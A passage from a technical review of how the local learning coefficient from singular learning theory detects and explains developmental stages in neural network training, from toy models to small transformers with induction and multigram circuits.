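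A third solution shows that the LLC may not reflect a change in what a network represents. This solution keeps the pentagon but sets the sixth bias to 1/12, so the network always outputs the average value of the input it does not represent. This lowers the loss to 0.0618 and raises the LLC to 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. If a network moved from this solution to the hexagon, it would start to represent a new input, but its true LLC would not change.

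The team first tested the Bayesian theory by drawing samples from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and sorting the samples by shape. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the free energy formula's prediction of about 600.

They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square solution so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions early on. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose at each step, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". One route went from a square to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with the adjusted bias. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. Their losses levelled off at the values calculated for the known solutions, and plateaus at lower loss had higher LLC estimates.

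This is good evidence that the estimate can rank real solutions by complexity. The estimator gave negative values for the most degenerate squares but still ranked them correctly. The evidence for a link between Bayesian and SGD transitions is weaker, because the switch from pentagon to hexagon that stood out in the posterior never appeared in training. SGD may be very unlikely to cross between the two regions. Most of the observed switches were between kinds of square, where the loss is not analytic, although Watanabe's theory requires it to be. The missing switch does not contradict Chen and colleagues' conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each transition seen in training. Their own analysis supports the conjecture for all but two of the observed switches, and was inconclusive for those two.

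The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the LLC is useful for detecting changes in training, because the same steps were visible in the loss. The LLC did show that each new solution was more complex than the last.

### A general method gives way to a memorised one

Carroll and colleagues chose a problem with two good solutions, one general and one tied to the training data. Each training sequence contains up to 16 pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a list of eight random numbers and *y* is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight hidden weights, **t**, are called the task, and the transformer has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next *y*. The researchers drew *M* tasks at random before training and built every sequence from one of them, so *M* measures the diversity of the training data.

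The general solution is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that discourages large weights:

**t̂** = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *X* and *Y* hold the earlier pairs, σ² is the variance of the noise (0.125) and *I* is the identity matrix. It works for new tasks as well as old ones. The memorising solution averages the *M* training tasks, giving each a weight proportional to

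exp(−Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − **t**ₘ·*x*ⱼ)² / 2σ²),

so that tasks which fit the earlier pairs count for most. On the training distribution this is the best possible predictor for any finite *M*, though its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as *M* grows. On new tasks it does worse. Error on new tasks therefore shows which solution a checkpoint resembles.

The team trained 24 transformers from the same initial weights. *M* ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one model drew a new task for every sequence. With very few tasks, the models learned the memorising solution directly. For *M* between 16 and 128, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as the models specialised. The turning point came at step 2,570 for *M* = 16 and step 14,700 for *M* = 128, out of 150,000. Models with 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there, while those with 182 and 256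 ended between the two solutions.

The memorising solution eventually prevails, as expected, because it has the lower loss. The free energy formula can explain why the general solution, ridge regression, appears first if the memorising solution's LLC rises with each additional task. When *M* is small, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so ridge regression never has an advantage. At intermediate *M*, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate, so it should be favoured only early in training. When *M* is large, memorising improves accuracy so little that the switch would need far more data than the run provides.

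LLC estimates from the end of training partly confirm this. They rise with *M* among the memorising models and cross the value for ridge regression at about the diversity where the temporary ridge stage begins. But they stop rising above *M* = 32, which the explanation did not predict. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the transformers only partly implement the memorising formula. The sampler had also not fully settled at the final checkpoints of the low-diversity models, which supply much of this evidence.

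The theory also doesn't readily explain why the high-diversity models kept using ridge regression during training. A Bayesian learner should always abandon it eventually, because the memorising solution has a lower loss for any finite *M*. The authors considered whether the transformers lacked capacity, needed longer training or had lost the ability to change, but reached no firm conclusion.

These estimates compare finished models, so they test the explanation more than the detector. An appendix follows the LLC through each run, which is closer to a test of detection. For some of the lower intermediate values of *M*, the estimate spikes near the step where error on new tasks is lowest. For higher values the spike is faint or absent, even though the behaviour still changes. The LLC declines in all the models at around the same time, which may hide the spike. A team that relied on the LLC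 curve could have missed a model's change from a general method to a memorised one.

A second measure did better. The researchers recorded every checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences from a task that all the training sets shared, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction matched the difference between the two solutions, although the analysis had used neither formula. They warn that random drift can produce similar curves and turning points under this analysis. They trusted the pattern because it agreed with the error on new tasks, but that check requires knowing what kind of change to expect.

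### Two heads divide a list

The solutions in the sorting study are less exact, but Urdshals and Urdshals could read them directly from the network. Their transformer receives ten different numbers between 0 and 50, then a separator, and must output the numbers in order. It has one layer with two attention heads and no multi-layer perceptron. For each head, one matrix gives how strongly each number attends to every other, and another gives how attending to a number affects the output. In a trained model, the current number attends most to the next larger number in the list, and the head copies that number to the output.

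The model learned to sort within the first few hundred steps, while the LLC rose steeply. The loss and the LLC then levelled off while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later the heads divided the range into separate blocks. As they did, the LLC fell and the loss improved slightly, so a network can reorganise itself into a simpler solution that also works better.

A falling LLC could merely reflect weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, so the authors trained a model without it. The LLC still fell sharply between about steps 2,000 and 10,000 as the heads specialised, although the division was less clean.

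A further stage appeared when the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the training lists was 2.2 instead of 4.7. One head covered less and less of the range until the LLC reached a minimum, then began to suppress the numbers that the other head copied. When the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose slightly, so the head was slightly raising the probability the model gave to correct answers.

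This late change prompted them to vary the gaps systematically. At an average gap of about 5, lists whose gaps varied little led one head to do almost all the sorting. More variation produced a suppressing head, and still more produced the division into blocks. Here studying a developmental stage led to a new finding about how training data shapes a network, which is the kind of result the two-step method is meant to produce.

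The LLC alone was not enough to identify these stages, however. Urdshals and Urdshals drew the boundaries using both curves and visible changes in the matrices. They say they would not have marked the stage in which the heads overlap if they had used only the peaks and troughs of their measures.

The LLC also did not reflect some changes that were clear in the matrices. In a three-head model, one head switched to suppression at around step 5,900 with no corresponding change in the LLC. In a two-head model with a larger vocabulary, one head came to copy the entire range late in training, again without a fall in the LLC. Yet the LLC fell slightly in a single-head model, where no division between heads was possible.

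### An agent looking for cheese

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, so there are no correct answers for it to predict. Elliott and colleagues adapted the free energy formula by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable one. Their proof covers the best strategies in environments without random transitions. For worse strategies where training may pause, the proof needs a further condition that must be checked case by case. The intermediate stages of their experiment involve such strategies, so applying the theory to them is partly conjecture.

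The agent is a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for getting there sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes. In the other episodes, it was equally likely to be anywhere in the grid. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

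The mouse used three main strategies in turn during training. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest route there. Finally it went straight to the cheese. The researchers assigned a checkpoint to a strategy when its action probabilities were close enough to that strategy's. This test uses neither the regret nor the LLC.

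Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimate was 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The estimate rose quickly at each switch while regret dropped, producing the same opposing steps as in the autoencoder. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, without steps, so it could not have been used to detect the switches. During the third stage the LLC gradually fell although the behaviour barely changed, which the authors attribute to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same strategy.

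Regret and the LLC moved together, so the LLC might have been just a way of measuring regret that takes more computation. The authors rejected a straight-line relationship between the two, but the relationship could still be curved. In a stronger test, they estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In those episodes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same, so the second and third strategies both have zero regret. The LLC still often spiked or changed slope when the model switched between them.

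Of the four studies, this result is the most encouraging for the two-step method, because the detector responded to a change that could not be seen in performance on the same data. The change also matters in practice, because if training had stopped at the second strategy, the mouse would have passed every test with cheese in the corner but gone to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. However, the signal was much noisier than the ordinary estimate and varied widely between runs. The researchers did not measure how often someone would have spotted the switch from the curve alone.

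### Few solutions, known in advance

All four studies tested the detector under favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues started runs near a square to make the switches easier to observe, and Elliott and colleagues chose the settings that most often produced two clear switches. Each network also had few possible solutions, and a switch between them usually changed much of what the network did. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon raises the LLC by a fifth, and the estimate for the mouse more than doubled at each switch. When a language model forms one new circuit among many, the rest of the network keeps working as before, and the same absolute change in the LLC would be a much smaller part of the total.

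The experimenters also knew which switches to expect, and could choose sampler settings, smoothing and plots with them in mind. None of them set a rule for marking boundaries on the LLC curve and then counted its hits, misses and false alarms. A blind test would be easy to run on the same models. One group would train the networks and pass only the LLC curves to a second group, which would mark the intervals it wanted to study. The regression transformers would suit this test well, because some switch from a general solution to a memorised one and others don't. The LLC declines late in training in both cases, so the second group could not count that decline as evidence of a switch.

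## The method applied to two small transformers

A language model has no short list of solutions to check a detector against, so researchers have to look for changes in the checkpoints to find out whether the boundaries on its LLC curve are meaningful. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the clearest complete example of the two-step method. The final version, from August 2025, replaces "Drives" in the title with "and", which is closer to what the experiments support.

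### Two models, one with a familiar circuit

The first model predicts the next token in text from the Pile, a large public collection of English writing and computer code. It has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no multi-layer perceptrons. About three-quarters of its 3.36 million weights are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions, and about 16% are in the heads. The team used the tokenizer from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, but cut its vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000. Training took 50,000 steps and covered about 5 billion tokens. The team saved the weights every 10 steps and used every tenth copy for most of the analysis.

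Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier researchers had seen two-layer attention-only models form induction heads. They therefore knew of one important event to expect during training and already had ways to measure it, although the LLC estimate doesn't use any of that knowledge.

The second model solves the same kind of regression problem as the transformers of Carroll and colleagues. It has two layers and 51,717 weights and, unlike the first model, includes multi-layer perceptrons. Each sequence holds eight input-output pairs and comes from a newly drawn task, so there is no fixed set of tasks to memorise. Training took 500,000 steps.

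### From a curve to boundaries

The detection step turns the LLC estimates into stage boundaries as follows.

1. Estimate the LLC at each checkpoint. The team restarted the sampler's random numbers from the same seed every time, so the same noise disturbed every checkpoint and the curve came out smoother.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a smooth curve through noisy points.
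3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step.
4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or comes close enough to zero.

The last step has two cases. At a peak or a trough, the slope passes through zero, so the boundary is easy to find. Between two rises, the curve may flatten without becoming level, so the team set a tolerance and treated any smaller slope as a plateau. They also required the slope at a boundary to be flatter than at the neighbouring checkpoints, because otherwise several adjacent checkpoints would each count as a boundary.

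Once a team has fixed these settings, a program can draw the boundaries without further judgement. But Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that four choices affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the time scale and the tolerance.

Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. The regression model's first stage ended at step 1,000. Of the model's 190 checkpoints, 100 were evenly spaced, about 5,000 steps apart, and would have missed the whole stage on their own. The team captured it by spacing the other 90 logarithmically, which put them closer together near the start.

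Whether part of the LLC curve counts as flat depends on whether time is measured linearly or logarithmically. In the language model, the LLC rose by 26.4 in the first 900 steps and by only 1.77 in the last 33,000, so its average slope per step was more than 500 times greater at the start. A per-step slope tolerance suited to early training would treat most of late training as one plateau. Logarithmic time makes the periods more comparable. The LLC rose by about 7.9 for each doubling of training time between steps 900 and 6,500, and by 8.6 between steps 8,500 and 17,000, although the earlier rise was four times as fast per step.

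The number of stages depends on the smoothing and the tolerance. The language model's third stage lasts 2,000 steps and changes the LLC by only 1.57, so heavier smoothing could merge it with the second and fourth stages into a single rise. The boundary at step 900 lies between two rises, so it may depend on the tolerance, unlike the peak at 6,500 and the trough at 8,500. The researchers suspect that the small vocabulary also helped make the plateau at 900 stand out. With a larger vocabulary, each pair of adjacent tokens would be rarer, and the model might not finish learning the common pairs at such a distinct moment.

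A team could adjust any of these settings until the boundaries fell near events it already knew about. It can guard against this by fixing the settings before running any follow-up test, or by choosing them on one training run and applying them unchanged to the next.

### Five stages in the language model

The procedure divided the language model's training into five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in LLC | What the follow-up found |
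|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | +26.4 | Prediction from bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens |
| LM2 | 6,500 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three and four tokens, and use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | +8.62 | Induction heads, and better use of earlier context |
| LM5 | 50,000 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

One follow-up test needed almost no hypothesis. The team took sample texts, compared the model's predictions before and after a stage, and coloured each token by how much the score of the correct answer had changed. During LM1, the model got better at finishing words whose second half usually follows the first, such as "ab/out" and "mot/ion". During LM2, it improved on longer sequences such as "P/y/th/on". During LM3 and LM4, it improved on the name "D/urs/ley", but only after the name had already appeared once in the text. A person still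 has to recognise the pattern among the coloured tokens, but the same comparison would work for a stage nobody had any expectations about.

The other tests measured particular skills. For LM1, the team used a bigram score,

−Σ *q*(*t*′ | *t*) log *p*(*t*′ | *t*),

where *q* is how often token *t*′ follows token *t* in the training data, *p* is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over every possible next token. The score is lowest when the model predicts exactly these frequencies. It reached its minimum at the end of LM1, when, according to *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, the gap from the best possible score was about 0.3 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. After that the model moved away from bigram frequencies because it had begun to use more than the current token.

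The model needs position information to use earlier tokens well, and it gets this from a learned vector for each position in the text. Setting all these vectors to zero made almost no difference to the loss until step 900, but raised it from then on. The vectors also became more orderly. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94% of the variation among them, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They apparently lay along something like a curved line, which would make it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens.

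For longer sequences, the team needed to distinguish learning specific phrases from getting better at using context in general. They took words and fragments that GPT-2's full vocabulary stores as single tokens, split them with the smaller vocabulary, and kept 1,000 common sequences of each length. They divided the average loss at the same position in ordinary text by the loss on the final token of these sequences. This ratio rises only if the model's predictions improve faster on the common sequences than on ordinary text. For sequences of three and four tokens, it rose sharply during LM2.

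The tests for the induction circuit used random tokens so that no head could score well by recognising familiar phrases. The previous-token score is the average weight a head gives to the token immediately before the current one. It rose over LM3 and LM4 in two first-layer heads. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. It rose during LM4 in two second-layer heads. Also during LM4, the model's loss on the 500th token of a text fell relative to its loss on the 50th, which indicates that it had learned to benefit from a long context.

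These results support some boundaries more strongly than others. The five stages cover the entire run, so any change would fall inside one of them, and only the timing of a change can be evidence for a boundary. That evidence is strongest at step 900, where the bigram score stops falling, position starts to matter and the predictions of common sequences begin to improve. It is weaker at step 8,500, which falls in the middle of the growth of the previous-token heads. Hoogland and colleagues write only that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour.

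LM5 takes up two-thirds of the training steps. The team notes that it might contain further stages, but the LLC estimates were too noisy late in training to draw conclusions. So the team had no findings for most of the run, although the loss was still falling. Either little of interest happened in that period, or changes took place that neither the detector nor the available tests could pick up.

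### Early signs of the induction circuit

For an induction circuit to work, its two heads must come to share a channel in the residual stream. The team tracked this with a composition score that can be computed from the weights alone:

‖*W*_QK *W*_OV‖ / (‖*W*_QK‖ ‖*W*_OV‖).

The matrix *W*_OV describes what the first-layer head writes to the stream, and *W*_QK describes how the second-layer head compares queries with keys. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if the second head's keys do not depend on anything the first head writes.

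The two future induction heads began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, at about step 900. Their prefix-matching scores did not rise until LM4, which began at step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues report that some first-layer heads paid more attention to the previous token during LM2, so their conclusion that the model laid the foundations of the circuit before any measurable change in its outputs or attention patterns is slightly too strong. It holds better for the second-layer heads and for the model's ability to use a long context.

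This experiment does not show that a team could recognise such early signs while a model was still training, and so have thousands of steps of warning before the skill appeared. The authors already knew which heads would form the circuit and plotted the scores for those heads. With eight heads in each layer, there are 64 pairs to follow, and in LM2 the future induction heads were also composing with first-layer heads that never joined the circuit. The scores for those other heads dropped only in later stages. The LLC could not have identified the right pairs either. It rose by 22.5 in LM2 while the model was also learning to use position and common phrases, so the curve did not distinguish the beginnings of an induction circuit from everything else.

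### The unexplained fall in LM3

During LM3 the first half of the induction circuit became visible in the attention patterns, yet the LLC fell. The companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, suggests interpreting a rise in the LLC as the formation of new structure and a fall as compression, in which the model discards information and moves to a simpler algorithm that performs as well. LM3 doesn't fit this interpretation easily, and the post says that its fall "remains mysterious". Something else in the network may have become simpler at the same time, lowering the LLC by more than the new heads raised it.

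The final paper suggests that the fall in the LLC may involve interaction between heads. A one-layer version of the language model complicates this idea because its LLC also fell, between steps 400 and 900. The paper does not closely investigate why. The two models' early development was almost identical, with the bigram score at its lowest and both position and common sequences coming into use at step 900. In both, the LLC fell before a noticeable bump in the loss. An induction circuit needs a later head to read what an earlier head wrote, which can't happen within one layer. If the two falls have the same cause, it can't be the formation of the induction circuit, although heads within a single layer could still be dividing up their work differently.

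In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model at around LM3. Until about the end of that stage, heads in both layers memorise simple multigrams, which are common groups of tokens that may have other tokens between them. First-layer heads then start to forget some of these and to support second-layer heads that handle more complex patterns, such as nested brackets. Forgetting would lower the LLC, so it may partly explain the fall. However, it continued long after step 8,500, when the LLC of the whole model was rising again, so this explanation works only if other changes later outweighed the forgetting.

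The fall is small compared with the total rise of about 58, but it is unlikely to be noise because the same stages, LM1 to LM4, appeared in all five training runs of the language model. The detector seems to have found a real event that the researchers could not fully explain, even with a well-studied circuit to examine.

### What the regression model adds

The regression model also went through five stages, which ended at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000, 320,000 and 500,000. In the first, LR1, it learned to ignore the examples and predict roughly zero, which is the best guess without them. In LR2, it learned to infer the rule from the examples. The LLC then fell during LR3 and LR4, and the team found no significant changes in LR5.

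The loss curve showed the first two of the four boundaries clearly, so the LLC was most useful for LR3 and LR4. During these stages the model continued to improve on typical sequences but became worse at sequences with unusually large inputs, a decline that the ordinary loss did not show.

The weights also changed in a way that could explain much of the fall in the LLC. Layer normalisation rescales the activations and then multiplies each channel by a learned weight. In LR3 many of these weights in the final normalisation step shrank towards zero, and in LR4 the collapse spread to earlier layers, until the model's predictions depended on only a handful of channels. When a channel's multiplier is zero, the weights that read from that channel have little or no effect and can vary freely, just as *b* can take any value in the network *abx* when *a* is zero. The collapse occurred without weight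 decay. Carroll and colleagues suspect that a similar collapse accompanied the late decline in the LLC of their own models.

The regression results also show that several changes can occur within a stage without producing a boundary. Roughly halfway through LR2's 39,000 steps, at around step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the last four examples but continued to improve on the first four. The trend in its response to unusually large inputs also changed at about that point. Near the end of the stage, the vectors that represent inputs and outputs began to collapse into fewer directions, and some heads settled into fixed attention patterns. The main deterioration on large inputs began at around step 75,000, well inside LR3, and ended near the boundary at step 126,000.

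The learning rate is a possible confounder. In these runs it climbed for the first 250,000 steps and then declined. Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained at higher learning rates had lower LLC estimates, so the schedule may have contributed to the fall in the LLC estimate during LR3 and the first part of LR4. Runs with a constant learning rate would help separate its effect from the model's development. The language model does not have this problem because its learning rate was constant.

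### Repeat runs and a comparison with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues trained each model five times, with different initial weights and a different data order. In the regression model, the five stages appeared every time with very little variation. In the language model, LM1 to LM4 appeared every time, but in three of the five runs the procedure divided LM5 further. The boundaries therefore don't depend on the particular run, except perhaps late in the language model's training.

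These repeats test the detector more than the interpretation. The authors say their account of what happened in each stage applies to the original runs. All five runs shared an architecture, a dataset and training settings, so their agreement does not show that another transformer would have the same stages. The authors don't claim that it would, and they describe the two models as case studies. A stronger test would use runs in which the known events happen at different times. For example, training on text with less repetition might delay the induction heads, and the later boundaries should then come later too.

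To see whether a more familiar measure would have found the same boundaries, the team also estimated two measures of curvature for the regression model, the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. These revealed only one of the four boundaries. They rose along with the LLC early in LR2, then began to fall at about step 20,000 while the LLC was still climbing. Curvature and the LLC both fell early in LR3, but curvature began rising again at about step 120,000.

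This shows that the LLC estimate contains information that curvature lacks, but it doesn't show that the LLC is the better detector. The comparison used the LLC's boundaries as the reference for hits and misses, so curvature could not score higher. The turn in curvature at step 20,000 counts as a disagreement, yet it comes shortly before the changes at around step 23,000 that the LLC did not mark. A fairer comparison would list the changes in behaviour and structure first, then score both measures against the list.

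The two measures may also differ most on the regression model. Under the formula for a tethered sampler in a simple bowl, a direction with loss *w*² contributes about 0.45 to the regression model's LLC estimate, close to the true value of 0.5. With the language model's settings, the same direction contributes only 0.15, because the tether is stronger relative to the loss. An estimate that low depends partly on curvature, so curvature might have done better on the language model.

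The two measures also agree in some other settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the LLC and an estimate of the Hessian's trace moved together while a network made its delayed switch from memorising to generalising, so either could have been used to detect the transition. They diverged only after training and test accuracy had both levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace began to rise.

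### How much was discovery

In the second step of the method, the team mostly confirmed what it had reason to expect of the language model. It took the prefix-matching score and the measure of long-context performance from the 2022 study of induction heads, and the composition score from an earlier paper on the same kind of model. The order of the stages also had a precedent. Researchers had already found that fully trained models with no attention layers learn bigrams, one-layer models learn simple patterns with a gap between tokens, and two-layer models form induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues showed that a single two-layer model goes through a similar sequence during training.

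The match between boundaries and events is therefore largely retrospective. It is still useful evidence, because the LLC procedure produced boundaries near some of the relevant changes without any information about bigrams or induction heads. But a team that had never heard of induction heads would have known that something happened between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and would have seen in the coloured texts that the model predicted some names better the second time they appeared. It would then have had to invent the tests that Hoogland and colleagues could borrow. The study doesn't measure how long that would take or how often such a team would succeed.

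The collapse of the normalisation weights in the regression model looks more like a discovery. There is a plausible explanation of why it should lower the LLC, and it coincided with a change in behaviour that ordinary performance did not show. The paper acknowledges that this explanation strictly requires the weights to reach zero, whereas the real ones only come close, and that other changes may have contributed to the fall.

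Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse. A team that only wants to choose checkpoints does not need a causal link, as long as the two reliably occur together. The link matters more for inferring what kind of structure has formed from the size or direction of an LLC change, and LM3 is a reason not to do that. To test the link, researchers could train the language model while preventing any head from attending to the previous token, which should block the usual induction circuit, and see whether the boundaries at 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 disappear. If they remained, something other than the circuit would have to be causing them.

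The original team did not present their list of changes as complete, and later studies of the same language model confirmed that it was not. The cooperation between layers that Wang and colleagues found forms a separate circuit that the first set of tests had missed. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) then found a structure involved in counting spaces and line breaks, which they consider one of the model's important developmental features. Some of it emerged during LM2 and LM3, stages in which the original team had looked at phrases and induction.

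The second discovery also shows how stage boundaries can be useful in practice. For their main pictures of the model's development, Wang, Baker and their co-authors used only four checkpoints, at or near the ends of LM1, LM3, LM4 and LM5. Those four were enough to show the new structure emerging, although four evenly spaced checkpoints might have shown it too. They had to measure each of the model's 16 attention heads separately to see it, because a single LLC for the whole network doesn't show which heads have changed.

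## Locating a change within the network

Wang and colleagues computed the LLC for one part of the small language model at a time, or on one kind of text at a time, to find out which heads had changed and on which kinds of text. This uncovered the circuit that links the model's two layers. Later studies measured how each head responds to individual tokens and uncovered the structure involved in counting spaces.

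### Refining the coefficient

Let *V* be the weights of one part of the network, such as a single head, and freeze all the other weights at their values in the checkpoint. The weight-refined LLC measures how freely the weights in *V* can then vary without raising the loss. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different body of text, *q*′, such as computer code. Researchers can also apply both restrictions together:

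λ(*w*\*; *V*, *q*′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0,

where vol(ε) is the volume of nearby settings of *V* whose loss on *q*′ is within ε of the checkpoint's. If *V* contains every weight and *q*′ is the training data, the result is the ordinary LLC. To estimate the refined version, the sampler moves only the weights in *V* and draws its batches from *q*′.

A head's coefficient also depends on the weights around it. Suppose that *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 in the network with output *abx*, whose correct answer is always zero. If *a* is held fixed, the loss is proportional to *b*², so *b* has a coefficient of 1/2. If training then moves *a* to zero, *b* no longer affects the output and its coefficient falls to zero, even though *b* has not changed. A fall in one head's curve can therefore come from a change elsewhere in the network.

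The coefficients of the parts don't have to add up to the coefficient of the whole. If the loss is (*a* + *b*)², each weight has a coefficient of 1/2 on its own. The pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, rather than 1, because raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

### Heads that separate as they specialise

To find out what each head did without relying on the LLC, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its average over the data (mean ablation) and collected the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. They sorted these tokens with automatic templates and by eye. In the first layer they found two previous-token heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, and five multigram heads, which predict common groups of tokens. The second layer has two induction heads and six more multigram heads.

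The weight-refined curves of these heads look similar early in training, then diverge. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves on ordinary text and on code, exactly recovered the head types when set to find three clusters in the first layer and two in the second. With four clusters in the second layer, the two heads that specialise in matching pairs, such as brackets or "neither" and "nor", formed their own group.

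This is encouraging, but each layer has only eight curves, and the researchers chose the number of clusters by looking at the results. Another algorithm, set to find two clusters in the second layer, grouped the pair-matching heads with the induction heads. The curves do seem to reflect something real about the heads, because those that had memorised more multigrams ended with higher coefficients (the squared correlation was about 0.8 in each layer).

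Measuring coefficients on code distinguished heads that looked alike on ordinary text. Repeated names and syntax are common in code, so the team correctly predicted that the induction heads would have higher coefficients on code and the multigram heads lower ones. By the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Ablation confirmed the difference, since removing that head hurt the model most on repetitions involving punctuation and special characters.

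The code curves for the two induction heads also peaked several thousand steps apart. When the researchers switched off one head and measured how much the model still gained from a long context, the remaining head's contribution appeared at about the time of its own peak. The whole-model curve had shown both heads forming in a single stage, LM4.

### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues began their search for a new circuit with a flagged interval, LM3. The two-layer model diverges from a one-layer model at about that time, so they suspected that heads in different layers were starting to work together on multigrams too complex for one head. If so, the model might have to drop some simpler multigrams to make room.

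The team used a trained one-layer transformer as the source of the data-refined loss, so each head's coefficient reflected how much that head contributed to predictions a one-layer model could make. From LM3 onwards, the coefficient fell for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for the second-layer ones. The fall was surprising because ablations showed that the first-layer heads remained important for predicting multigrams throughout training. This suggested to the team that these heads were taking on a supporting role.

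The most direct of several tests supporting this account examined a second-layer head that specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded the bracket head's resulting output, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run, so any extra loss had to come through the bracket head. On synthetic sentences with one kind of bracket nested inside another, the intervention began to raise the loss at about the predicted time. With a single pair of parentheses, it raised the loss somewhat during LM4 but very little by the end of training. The first-layer heads therefore seem to matter most when brackets are nested.

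Composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers changed at a similar time, falling during LM2 and rising together during LM4. Individual patterns also moved between heads. At step 8,500, a first-layer head was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago", but by the end of training a second-layer head was.

The evidence is strongest for the bracket head. The claim that all 11 multigram heads belong to one circuit rests mainly on the composition scores, which show that a connection is available but not that the model uses it. Still, this is a good example of the two-step method producing a discovery. The whole-model LLC showed which period of training to study, the refined LLC narrowed the search to a group of heads, and interventions tested what those heads did.

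### Simpler measures and repeated runs

Other measures identified some of the same heads. Wang and colleagues computed the trace of the Hessian for each head and found that it partly separated the types of head, though the curves were noisier. When computed for the whole model, the trace did not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3. It needed little tuning, unlike the LLC.

Ablation scores, measured throughout training, also distinguished several types of head. They revealed one unusual first-layer head more clearly than the refined LLC did, though the refined LLC better showed that this head would end up as an ordinary multigram head. At step 8,500, the head spread its attention across the single spaces in the preceding text. Another kind of ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different text, ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the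 refined LLC.

Three further training runs produced similar curves, although two of the four runs had one induction head instead of two. In some runs the whole-model LLC did not fall during LM3. By contrast, LM3 appeared in all five runs by Hoogland and colleagues, though the two teams used somewhat different sampler settings. The coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2 in every run, so the refined curves showed a change that the whole-model curve sometimes did not.

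The team already knew the heads' types from ablations when it interpreted their curves. A harder question is whether a part's geometry can reveal its role in a circuit that researchers have identified separately. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find a bracket-matching circuit, then compared the geometry of all 144 attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons with the effect of removing each one.

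One of their measures was the Fisher trace, a form of curvature that reflects how strongly small changes in a part's weights affect the model's predictions. Changes in this measure between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of removing the part, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, which is more useful for finding when a change happened than where.

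The number of directions in which the data constrain a part's weights is closer to the local learning coefficient (LLC), and it was more specific to individual parts. Across all the parts, it tracked changes in causal effect, but it did not track the continued growth of a circuit component that had already formed. A refined LLC is therefore useful for choosing which heads to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

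### How a head responds to one token

A data-refined LLC requires someone to choose the data. Susceptibilities reduce this dependence by measuring each head's response to thousands of individual tokens, which researchers can then group afterwards. For a part *C* of the network and a token *y* that follows context *x*, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ(*w*), ℓ(*w*) − *L*(*w*)].

Here φ is the rise in average loss when only the weights in *C* move away from the checkpoint, ℓ is the loss on this token, and *L* is the average loss over all text. The covariance is over the weights the sampler visits near the checkpoint.

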